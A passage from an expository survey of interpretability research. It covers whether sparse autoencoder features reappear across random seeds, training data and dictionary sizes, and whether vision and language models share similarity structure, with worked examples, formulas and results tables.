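Feature numbers don't correspond across dictionaries, so researchers have to match features by comparing their directions. They usually count two features as a match if their cosine similarity reaches a threshold, most often 0.7. Although this allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, unrelated features practically never reach the threshold by chance, because two random directions in a space of 512 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.04.

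A threshold doesn't settle which feature to compare with which. Under the best-match rule, each feature goes with the nearest feature in the other dictionary, even if several features then have the same partner. Under one-to-one assignment, each feature gets its own partner, and a procedure called the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total cosine. The rules can disagree even when each dictionary has only two features:

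| | B1 = (0.96, 0.28) | B2 = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A1 = (1, 0) | 0.96 | 0 |
| A2 = (0.8, 0.6) | 0.94 | 0.6 |

A1 and A2 both match B1 best, with scores of 0.96 and 0.94, and both pairs pass the threshold. One-to-one assignment pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, because this gives a higher total (0.96 + 0.6) than pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 (0 + 0.94). A2 then fails the threshold because its score with B2 is only 0.6.

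Paulo and Belrose (2025) use a stricter version of one-to-one assignment in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Each feature has a decoder direction and an encoder direction, and the encoder direction determines when the feature is active. They match the encoder directions and the decoder directions separately, and count a feature as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7.

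### A different starting point

The simplest way to repeat the analysis is to change only the random seed. Paulo and Belrose did this with two dictionaries of 32,768 features, trained on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. For dictionaries of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent were shared. The cosine similarities between paired features fell into two groups, one of close matches and one of pairs with little in common, with few in between. The researchers call the features in the second group orphans.

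With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of the features in a dictionary were still orphans, with no counterpart in any of the other eight, and this share was falling slowly as more dictionaries were trained. Some orphans were meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature and scored the descriptions by how well they predicted the feature's activity. Features that returned in more dictionaries scored higher on average, but one orphan, active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865 out of 1. Its cosine with its assigned partner was only 0.10, so anyone who had trained only the other dictionary would have missed it.

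How many features return also depends on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on Google's Gemma-2-2B, 2 per cent of features strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29 per cent after 50 million. The dictionaries needed much less data to rebuild activations almost as well as the reference than to match its features. Two dictionaries can therefore rebuild activations about equally well with largely different features.

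Ghosh and colleagues also prove that different runs would eventually find the same features if they shared an objective, the samples became representative, training approached an optimal solution, and all optimal solutions contained the same features. The disagreement between seeds casts doubt on this last condition, called identifiability.

Researchers can raise the matching rate by changing how they train the dictionaries, but the rate alone can be misleading. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights and trained dictionaries on Pythia-70M from three seeds. The proportion of live features (those that training had not shrunk to almost nothing) that were strictly shared rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. But the number of live features fell from 16,384 to 1,699 in the setting where they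 report it, so the number of shared features rose only from at most about 330 to about 600. Much of the increase in the rate came from the drop in live features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked how often each individual feature returns. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Their autoencoders were of a type called TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients, here 64, and sets the rest to zero. All 96 runs used the same data in the same order. The researchers took one dictionary as the starting point and calculated a reappearance rate for each of its features:

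$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other dictionaries with a match for feature } i}{95}$$

They used the best-match rule on decoder directions, with a threshold of 0.7. When they tried one-to-one assignment instead, the sets of features matched by the two rules overlapped by almost 98 per cent, so the choice of rule made little difference here.

The average rate was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its rate is at least 0.95, which means a match in at least 91 of the other 95 dictionaries, and unstable if it has a match in at most four. For this setting, they report that 52.2 per cent of features were stable and 9.8 per cent unstable in one comparison, and 44.7 and 8.0 per cent in another. In both cases, more than a third of the features belong to neither group, and most of the study's comparisons leave them out. The average of 0.75 can't be compared directly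 with Paulo and Belrose's 42 per cent, because they used a stricter rule, dictionaries twice as large, and a different model.

Unstable features were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. Unstable features mostly responded to the letters in a word, such as "Tor" at the beginning, whereas a typical stable feature responded to "so as to" and similar ways of expressing purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of the descriptions of unstable features and 11.3 per cent of the descriptions of stable ones. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 correctly sorted 88 per cent of a test set into stable and unstable features.

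The researchers then set some features to zero and measured how much worse the rebuilt activations and GPT-2's next-token predictions became. Unstable features are active less often, so the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones. Removing the stable features still had a much larger effect on both. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to know what GPT-2 mainly relies on, but a rare unstable feature can still matter a great deal on the few texts that activate it.

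As training increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell and then levelled off at about 8 per cent. The older type of autoencoder, which penalises the total size of the coefficients, was much more repeatable. With about 62 features active at a time, 81 per cent of its features were stable and 0.3 per cent were unstable. But it accounted for 83.3 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 89.2 per cent for a TopK autoencoder with 64 active features. The share of features that return therefore depends partly on how much of the network's activity a researcher is willing to leave out.

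To test whether the method would produce repeatable features whatever the network contained, Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, although features from the random network could still receive descriptions that scored well. The stable features in the trained GPT-2 therefore depend on something the model had learned.

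### A region that returns without its directions

A feature may have no match because the other dictionary has no features in that part of the space, or because it covers the same part with different directions. Suppose one dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another contains the same axes turned 45 degrees, (0.707, 0.707) and (−0.707, 0.707). Every cosine between the two dictionaries has an absolute value of 0.707. All the features match at a threshold of 0.70 and none match at 0.75, even though both dictionaries span the same plane.

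Both dictionaries can also rebuild any point in the plane, if we allow negative coefficients for simplicity. In the second dictionary, the activation (4, 3) is about 4.95 × (0.707, 0.707) − 0.71 × (−0.707, 0.707).

Whether one pair of axes gives a lower training penalty depends on where the activations lie. If they all lie along the original axes, the first dictionary gives a lower penalty, because it represents the point (1, 0) with a single coefficient of 1, whereas the turned axes need two coefficients whose sizes add up to 1.41. If the activations are spread evenly around a circle, turning the axes doesn't change the average penalty, so the seed determines which pair we get.

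Gerasimov and colleagues found signs that unstable features in GPT-2 tend to come from the same region of activation space in every run, even when no individual direction returns. A simple classifier trained to recognise the unstable directions in one dictionary worked almost as well on the others. The subspace that best covered one dictionary's unstable features also covered those of other dictionaries well.

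But that region is very large. Activations in GPT-2 have 768 dimensions. By a measure called effective rank, the unstable features were spread over roughly 450 to 500 of them, compared with about 620 for an equally large set of stable features. A random direction would on average have about 60 per cent of its squared length inside a region of that size. The finding makes it unlikely that unstable features are pure noise, but it doesn't identify a small subspace for any particular concept.

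Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether ambiguity about axes could produce instability on its own. They built artificial activations in a 32-dimensional space, each the sum of eight features drawn from a set of 100 known ones. Eighty features pointed in many different directions, and the other twenty lay in a single plane. Across seeds, the eighty returned almost every time and the twenty about a quarter of the time, although the dictionaries recovered the plane much better than chance.

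The twenty features in this experiment were real, since the researchers had put them there. They recovered some of these features by taking the examples on which only one unstable feature was active, subtracting everything the other features accounted for, and grouping the remainders. This required knowing how many features were in the plane, which nobody knows for a real model. But the experiment shows that when only a plane returns, we cannot conclude that the network has no individual features within it.

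Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that some concepts have no privileged set of directions to recover. Many concepts, such as age, temperature and colour, vary continuously. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found that activations for such concepts form curves and surfaces, which they call manifolds, and that activations for the days of the week form a loop. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. They admit that they use the word "manifold" partly by convention and partly in hope, because nobody has shown that these shapes meet the strict mathematical definition.

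A dictionary made of straight directions can represent a curve in several ways:

- In subspace capture, one small group of features is active for every point on the curve, and the sizes of their coefficients give the position.
- In tiling, each feature is active on one stretch of the curve, as if there were one feature for cold weather and another for mild weather.
- In dilution, many redundant features are active at once, some covering a short stretch and others a long one.

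Bhalla and colleagues found that real dictionaries mostly mix the first two in a fragmented way, which is dilution. Several sets of features can then represent the same curve equally well, so two seeds can give different results without either being wrong. This would also explain why steering with one feature often works badly, since pushing an activation in a straight line takes it off the curve.

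Tiling can also make two dictionaries look more alike than they are. Suppose one dictionary has seven features evenly spaced around the loop of days, one centred on each day, and a second has seven features shifted by half a day. Neighbouring features from the two dictionaries are about 26 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is 0.90. Every feature therefore has a close match in the other dictionary, even though the first has a feature for Wednesday and the second has one for the change from Wednesday to Thursday.

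For these reasons, Bhalla and colleagues recommend looking for groups of features. Their method uses the features' activity, not just their directions, to find those that tend to be active together, as in subspace capture, or to exclude one another, as tiles do. In tests on artificial data, it recovered the known groups even from dictionaries that had broken up the curves.

### A larger dictionary

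Repeating the analysis with more features raises a different problem, because the larger dictionary may make finer divisions. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the divisions become final at some size. It calls a set of units canonical if the set is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). It compares eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

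To test whether a smaller dictionary was complete, researchers inserted features from a larger one into it. If the rebuilt activations improved, the feature had added new information; if they got worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, which was now counted twice. In GPT-2, features tended to bring an improvement when their highest cosine similarity to any feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. The dictionary with 1,536 features had 657 that lacked a close counterpart in the dictionary with 768. One of these was active on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had similarities of only about 0.3. On texts where this feature was active, the smaller dictionary's errors rose by 0.589, compared with 0.293 for the larger one, so the smaller dictionary was missing some of the information in those texts.

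The larger dictionaries failed on atomicity instead. Leask and colleagues explain why using coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have three features for colours and three for shapes, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine features could have one for each combination and represent the same square with just one. Since training rewards using few features at a time, it favours the nine compounds, although they add no information.

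Compounds can also produce false matches at the usual cosine threshold of 0.7. If "blue" is (1, 0) and "square" is (0, 1), an equal mixture of them is (0.707, 0.707), which has a cosine of 0.707 with both. "Blue square" therefore counts as a counterpart of both "blue" and "square", though neither has returned as a separate feature.

To test whether real features were compounds, Leask and colleagues treated the 49,152 directions in a large GPT-2 dictionary as data and trained another sparse autoencoder on them. The second autoencoder broke each direction into about four parts on average, from a set of 2,304. The "Albert Einstein" feature had parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent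 for guessing. The parts accounted for only about 55 per cent of the variation in the directions. Still, it's hard to regard "Einstein" as a basic unit when "scientist" and "German" are recognisable parts of it.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a unique and complete set of basic features, and that researchers should choose the size that suits their task. If they are right, asking whether another system has the same feature makes sense only once we specify how finely we divide representations into features.

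### Atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that basic features may exist after all, and that current dictionaries recover only some of them. Their starting point is a postulate about the activation $f(x)$ that a model computes for a text $x$:

$$f(x) = A z(x) = z_1(x)\,a_1 + z_2(x)\,a_2 + \dots + z_M(x)\,a_M$$

Each $a_i$ is the direction of one atom, and the nonnegative number $z_i(x)$ is how active that atom is. There are $M$ atoms, but at most $K$ are active for any text. The directions must be distinct enough that two different combinations of up to $K$ atoms never give the same activation.

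Their uniqueness theorem compares the atoms with any rival dictionary, $f(x) = B u(x)$, that has $m$ directions, uses at most $k$ at a time and rebuilds every activation exactly. The rival must consist of the same atoms in a different order if any of these conditions holds:

- $m = M$ and $k = K$
- $k < K$
- $m < M$ and $k < 2K$

So no exact description uses fewer features at a time than a description in atoms, and an exact dictionary with fewer entries than there are atoms must sometimes use at least twice as many features at a time. Peng and colleagues compare this to inventing a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day might make up one word for the two together. She would then need a second word, meaning "without the sidewalk", to describe a tree alone, so her vocabulary would be no smaller than if she had separate words for tree and sidewalk.

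The theorem requires richness, which roughly means that every combination of $K$ atoms occurs, with their strengths varying freely. If "tree" occurs sometimes with "sidewalk" and sometimes with "river", the two pairs span different planes that meet only along the direction for "tree". This rules out rotated axes. But if two directions occur only with each other, as the two coordinates of a loop might, richness fails and the theorem no longer identifies the real axes. It therefore does not resolve the ambiguity that Bhalla and colleagues describe. Peng and colleagues reply that ordinary features can produce curved patterns merely by being active together, and they recover curves for dates and colours from small sets of features. Atoms could therefore underlie a curve, though other sets of directions might describe it equally well.

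Real dictionaries are also too small to hold every atom, and they rebuild activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues deal with this in a second theorem, the recovery principle. Let $p_i$ be the proportion of texts on which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these proportions for all atoms rarer than the $m$th most common. A dictionary of size $m$ recovers atom $i$ whenever

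$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, so more atoms qualify, beginning with the most common. The proof assumes that training comes close to the best possible result, that the dictionary uses the right number of features at a time, and that no atom always brings another with it. A further theorem covers cases such as "jazz", which always brings "music" with it.

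The guarantee is weak, as the researchers acknowledge. If the second most common atom is a quarter as common as the first, the third a ninth, and so on, then quadrupling the size of the dictionary only doubles the number of atoms it is guaranteed to recover. Because $C$ is unknown, the theory predicts that some features will persist but not how many. A moderate rate of matching is consistent with the theory, but a much lower rate would have been too.

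Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. These models turn a whole text into a single list of numbers for uses such as search. The dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 features.

The first prediction is that many features in a small dictionary will also appear in every larger one. In the dictionaries with 4,096 features, 72.6 per cent of the Gemini directions and 69.4 per cent of the Nemotron directions had a match in all five larger dictionaries. The second prediction is that dictionaries trained on different texts will share features. Between 26 and 59 per cent of features matched, even when one dictionary was trained on Wikipedia-based collections and the other was not. For comparison, the researchers used principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which the data vary most.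 At most 15 per cent of its directions matched, and usually almost none did.

The third prediction is that a large enough dictionary will contain both broad and narrow features, so a broad feature that splits up should eventually return. This happened with words beginning with "a". A small Gemini dictionary had one feature for all of them, medium-sized dictionaries had separate features for "ab", "ap" and so on instead, and the largest had both a general "a" feature and narrower ones. But when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use more features at a time, the general feature no longer went missing, so dictionary size may not have been the main reason it did.

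They also repeated some of the Gemini dictionaries with a different seed:

| Features in the dictionary | Active at a time | Matched with another seed | Matched in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) |

As the dictionaries grew, the percentage of features that returned with another seed fell, but the number that returned rose 38-fold. Paulo and Belrose interpreted a falling percentage as a sign that larger dictionaries diverge more. According to the atomic theory, a growing set of common features returns reliably, while the rare ones at the end of the list do not. Consistent with this, Peng and colleagues found that more common features were more likely to persist. The number of features active at a time also changed between the second and third rows,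 so dictionary size may not explain the whole decline.

Peng and colleagues call a direction that mixes several atoms a molecule. One Gemini feature responded to the word "transform", to electrical transformers and to the Transformers films, but the largest dictionary had separate features for these. They suspect that the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is also a molecule, because its direction is close to those of features for Alcatraz and other places in San Francisco, and all of these may share a part for the area. On this view, "Einstein" split into parts because the GPT-2 dictionaries used too few features at a time. They used about 35 to 44 whether they had 768 features or 98,304, whereas Peng and colleagues raised the number from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew.

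In GPT-2, however, using more features at a time made the dictionaries less repeatable, even though it is supposed to separate the atoms. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the number from 32 to 80, the unstable share rose from 5.3 to 11.8 per cent. The theory could still be right if those dictionaries were too small or the training too imperfect, but we can't assume that what holds for embedding models also holds inside a chatbot. Peng and colleagues call the internal layers of language models a natural next test.

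### Feature, subspace or family

A substantial share of features return individually when the analysis is repeated. If a direction has a close match in at least 91 of 95 other dictionaries, we don't need a vaguer unit to describe what repeats. It is still worth checking what activates the matches, because compounds and shifted tiles can also pass a matching threshold of 0.7.

A subspace is often more repeatable, but it is too coarse to be a concept on its own. The plane that contains the loop of days is the same whichever axes we choose, but we can't tell from the plane alone which part of it stands for Wednesday. The plane also can't be correct or incorrect, as an activation can be when it represents what day it is. To get content that can be correct or incorrect, we have to add where in the plane the network's activations fall for different inputs. Those positions don't depend on which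 dictionary we use, since all the dictionaries describe the same activations.

A family of features can identify both a region and the positions within it. If one dictionary divides the loop into seven days and another divides it into seven periods that start at noon, the individual features may have no exact counterparts, but each group as a whole can indicate the same day. The same is true if one dictionary has features such as "blue" and "square" and another has features for nine coloured shapes. The best general answer is therefore that the repeatable unit is a family, which may have only one member. So far, the evidence that small families return is less direct than the evidence for single features. Gerasimov and colleagues showed that one very large region returns, but counting how often particular groups, such as the one for the days of the week, return across seeds would be a more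 direct test.

So if feature 22860, the one for gender, were missing from a second dictionary for the same model, that alone would not mean that the model had a private concept, or that it had no concept of gender. Researchers would first have to check whether a group of features in the second dictionary plays the same role. Even if the feature did return with every seed, it could still be peculiar to that model, because the test involves only one model.

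## Comparing models by the similarities they represent

A feature could appear with every random seed and still be peculiar to one model, so the next test has to compare at least two models. Separately trained models have no dimensions in common, but we can compare which things each model represents as similar. Laakso and Cottrell did this for Churchland's theory by correlating the distances between representations in one network with those in another. If a concept is a place in a similarity structure, two models share the concept of a bridge when "bridge" has the same near and distant neighbours in both. Since 2024, researchers have tested hundreds of pairs of models for this kind of agreement, and they disagree about how much there is.

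### Two kinds of measure

For both kinds of measure, the researcher first gives two models the same $n$ inputs. If one model takes pictures and the other takes text, the researcher uses matched pairs, such as photographs and their captions. Within each model, the researcher then computes how similar the activations are for every two inputs. This gives an $n \times n$ table of similarities for each model.

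Some measures compare the whole tables. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, ranks all the distances within each model and correlates the two rankings. If $D^A_{ij}$ is the distance between inputs $i$ and $j$ in model A, and $D^B_{ij}$ the distance in model B, then

$$\mathrm{RSA} = \operatorname{corr}\big(\operatorname{rank} D^A_{ij},\ \operatorname{rank} D^B_{ij}\big) \quad \text{over all pairs } i<j$$

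Only the order of the distances matters, so doubling every distance in one model leaves the score unchanged.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses inner products, which depend on the lengths of two arrows as well as the angle between them. The inner product of (4, 3) and (1, 2) is 4 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 10. The researcher subtracts each model's average activation from all its activations, then fills a table $K$ with the inner products for one model and a table $L$ with those for the other:

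$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

This is the cosine similarity between the two tables, each treated as one long list of numbers. Large entries count most, so the score depends mainly on the few directions in which the activations vary most.

Other measures ignore most of the table and look only at neighbours. Let $N^A_k(i)$ be the set of the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in model A. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common:

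$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N^A_k(i)\cap N^B_k(i)|}{k}$$

The two kinds of measure can give very different results. Suppose two models each place six words on a line:

| | cat | dog | car | van | rose | tulip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 30 | 31 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 1 | 30 | 31 | 10 | 11 |

Every word has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the nearest-neighbour score at $k = 1$ is the maximum of 1. But the animals are nearer to the vehicles in model 1 and nearer to the flowers in model 2. If we rank all 15 distances in each model and correlate the rankings, the correlation is only about 0.04.

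The rows of the tables are inputs, such as photographs, and the scores describe how a whole layer arranges them, so none of these measures compares individual features.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim based on such measures. It argues that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality", meaning a representation of how likely the events behind our data are to occur, separately and together. The paper's title refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In the paper's comparison, pictures and texts are the shadows, and a model that learns from enough of them learns to represent the world that produced them.

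The first comparison used photographs of places and covered 78 vision models that differed in design, training data and training goal. The models that did well on more tasks from a standard visual test set arranged the photographs in similar ways, while the weak models differed from one another.

They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the captions it represented as most similar tended to match the pictures a vision model represented as most similar. Language models that matched vision models more closely also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

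The trend was clear, but the scores were low. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement with the original 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours for each. The vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA scored 0.135, which means that on average the two models had one or two neighbours out of ten in common. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues had also tried another measure, CKA, and reported only a weak trend.

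Huh and colleagues explain the convergence by pointing out that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models trained on more tasks have less room to differ. They add that larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best solution, and that training favours simple solutions.

They also offer a mathematical argument, which Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, reconstruct. It uses pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance:

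$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

If cups appear in 2 per cent of scenes and coffee in 1 per cent, they would appear together by chance in 0.02 per cent. If they occur together in 0.5 per cent, the ratio is 25 and the PMI is about 3.2. Some common training methods push the inner product of two activations towards the PMI. If pictures and captions both recorded every event exactly, any two events would have the same PMI in both, so a vision model and a language model would end up with the same table of similarities.

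The argument assumes that no information is lost, but ordinary captions leave some out. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the example of touch, which can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

### Correcting for chance

A similarity score means little until we know what two unrelated models would get. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two ways larger models get higher scores without being more alike.

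The first is width, which is how many numbers an activation contains. When width is large and the inputs are few, even random tables resemble each other. The chance score for CKA grows roughly in proportion to the width divided by the number of inputs, a ratio that reached 8 in the re-examined comparisons. For the nearest-neighbour score, chance is $k/(n-1)$ at any width.

Depth can also inflate the similarity score. Researchers usually don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer model gives 768 chances of a high score by luck, and deeper models give more.

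Their correction handles both problems by repeating the whole analysis on data that cannot contain a real match:

1. Shuffle the captions, so that pictures no longer go with their own captions.
2. Compare all the layers again and keep the best score.
3. Repeat this many times, and find the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed.
4. Set any real score at or below $\tau$ to zero, and rescale the others as

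$$s_{\text{cal}} = \frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}$$

For example, with a threshold of 0.30, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.10/0.70, or about 0.14, while a perfect score of 1 stays at 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 pictures and captions. The correlation between the CKA score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how well one set of points fits another after the best rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For the nearest-neighbour score, it stayed at about 0.85. So the size of the models explained most of the trend in the whole-table measures, but not the trend in shared neighbours.

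They also found that models increasingly agreed on which inputs were neighbours without agreeing on how far apart those neighbours were. They therefore propose the weaker claim that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, and name it after Plato's student Aristotle.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest why things would have the same nearest neighbours in different models even when the distances differ. In their account, each thing has a small set of attributes, and an activation is approximately the sum of the directions for those attributes, plus noise. Suppose every animal or vehicle has four attributes, each with a strength of 0.5 along its own perpendicular direction. If a cat and a dog share three attributes, the inner product of their activations is 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If a cat and a car share one, it is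 0.25. These values are the same whichever perpendicular directions a model uses, so dogs are closer to cats than cars are in every such model. But if one model gives more strength to shape and another to habitat, the inner products will differ.

Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on a variety of models and measured the similarities between inputs using the autoencoders' coefficients instead of the raw activations. The resulting tables of similarities often matched better across models. This suggests that the similarities models share depend partly on the kind of features interpretability researchers look for. But it doesn't match individual features in one model to features in another, because the measures still compare inputs.

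They also found that language models and text-embedding models matched each other more closely on common English words than on rare ones. Similarly, Grindrod and colleagues found that "know" kept its neighbours while "glass" lost all of them. So if there are private arrangements of meanings, they are more likely to be found in rare words than in common ones.

### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

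In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, two quite different things may count as neighbours because nothing closer is available. If the collection contains only one other car, it will probably be the nearest neighbour of a given car for both a vision model and a language model. In a collection with thousands of cars, the nearest neighbours may reasonably differ, with the vision model matching the car to one photographed from the same angle and the language model matching it to a caption that names the same make.

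Koepke and colleagues tested this by searching for neighbours in much larger collections:

| Pictures and captions to choose from | Score with 1 neighbour | Score with 10 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million | 0.001 | 0.008 |

A score of 0.008 is still far above chance, but it means that fewer than one neighbour in a hundred matches. The larger collection makes the test harder, since the nearest ten of 15 million are much closer than the nearest ten of 1,024. Even so, when the researchers compared two vision models or two language models in the same way, the scores stayed between 0.35 and 0.62.

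The score for vision and language stays stable if the number of neighbours grows with the collection, so that it always covers the nearest 1 per cent. In a collection of 15 million, that is 150,000 neighbours, enough to include most kinds of car. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are also about 1 per cent, so we should read the "local" agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction as agreement about broad categories.

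The link with ability also depends on the size of the neighbourhood compared. With a million pictures and ten neighbours, better language models no longer matched the vision model more closely, but the trend returned when the neighbourhood covered 1 per cent of the pictures. Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original small test on 55 language models, including recent ones. When they measured ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the straight line fitted to the 2024 models predicted the recent models' scores worse than guessing their average would have. The trend partly continued when they used tests closer to plain text prediction. They kept the vision models fixed, so better vision models might allow closer matches.

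A low score can reflect an uneven collection of pictures and captions as well as a real difference between models. Pictures and captions need not match one to one. When the researchers added extra pictures for each caption, or extra captions for each picture, the usual scores fell, because a picture's nearest neighbour was now often another picture for the same caption.

They avoided this problem by using RSA and CKA on a standard collection of labelled photographs, with a detailed caption for each. Two vision models from different families had an RSA of about 0.82, and two from the same family about 0.95. By RSA, the similarity between vision and language models was only 51 to 58 per cent of the similarity between vision models. By CKA, which mostly reflects broad differences, it was 83 to 92 per cent. Longer captions narrowed the gap, but only up to a length of between 100 and 250 words,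 so short captions that leave things out don't seem to be its only cause.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. They compare the models to animals with different senses, which the biologist Jakob von Uexküll described as each living in its own perceptual world. Some of their figures fit this conclusion less well, because the gap between vision and language is about as large for categories as for details. Within single categories, the similarity between vision and language models was 77 to 85 per cent of that between vision models. For the averages of whole categories, it was about 84 per cent, with an RSA of 0.79 compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. The gap is larger still when RSA ranks all the distances together. The nearest-neighbour results are better evidence for the conclusion.

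Whether two models share a concept depends heavily on how finely their similarities are compared. A vision model and a language model may both place cars near vans and far from tulips, yet represent different cars as alike. They have different concepts of a car if a concept is an exact place in a similarity structure, but the same concept if a rough place is enough. Anyone who accepts a rough place must then say how rough it may be, which was already the difficulty for philosophers who wanted to replace identical concepts with similar ones. Language models are much closer to one another. Six models from different families had an RSA of 0.94 to 0.98, even within single categories.

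### Links and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) questions whether the contrast between local and global agreement was the right one. The nearest-neighbour score is local, but it also ignores distances and uses only which items are neighbours. CKA is global and depends on the size of the similarities. When the nearest-neighbour score survives a correction and CKA doesn't, either difference could explain the result.

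To separate the two, the researchers needed a global measure that ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the points, directly or through other points. A tree with $n$ points has $n-1$ links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. In the six-word example, both trees link cat to dog, car to van and rose to tulip. Model 1 also links dog to car and van to rose, while model 2 links dog to rose and tulip to car. Three of the five links match, so the score is 0.6.

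All 204 pairs of vision and language models still shared significantly more links than expected by chance after Gröger and colleagues' correction. Larger models generally shared more links, as with nearest neighbours, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968.

The researchers then gave each shared neighbour or link less weight the more the two models disagreed about its length. If the lengths are $d_A$ and $d_B$, each measured relative to the long distances in its own model, the weight is

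$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log d_A - \log d_B|}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\tau$ sets how strict the comparison is and is unrelated to the threshold in the correction for chance. If one length is 10 per cent greater than the other, the weight is about 0.91 at $\tau = 1$, about 0.39 at $\tau = 0.1$, and practically zero at $\tau = 0.01$.

| Strictness | Agreement left, neighbours | Agreement left, tree links |
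|---|---|---|
| $\tau = 1$ | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| $\tau = 0.1$ | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| $\tau = 0.01$ | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter test was bound to lower the scores, as the researchers say. More tellingly, larger models lost much of their advantage as the test became stricter, for both neighbours and tree links. The researchers conclude that models converge on which things belong together, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

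The evidence for the distances is good, but the spanning tree partly reflects local structure. If no two distances are equal, the tree contains the link from each point to its nearest neighbour. One link can do this for at most two points, so with 1,024 points, at least 512 of the 1,023 links join a point to its nearest neighbour. Some of the near-perfect correlation between the two scores must come from this overlap. The study also used the original 1,024 pictures and captions, so it can't show whether the shared links would remain in a collection of millions.

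### Comparisons with people

Researchers can study which things people consider similar by showing them three objects and asking which is the odd one out. Someone who picks the hammer from a cat, a dog and a hammer has treated the cat and the dog as the most similar pair. In a study that Ramidi and Scharp describe, Du and colleagues (2025) analysed 4.7 million such judgements about 1,854 objects. The judgements came from people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, an early Google model that also accepts images.

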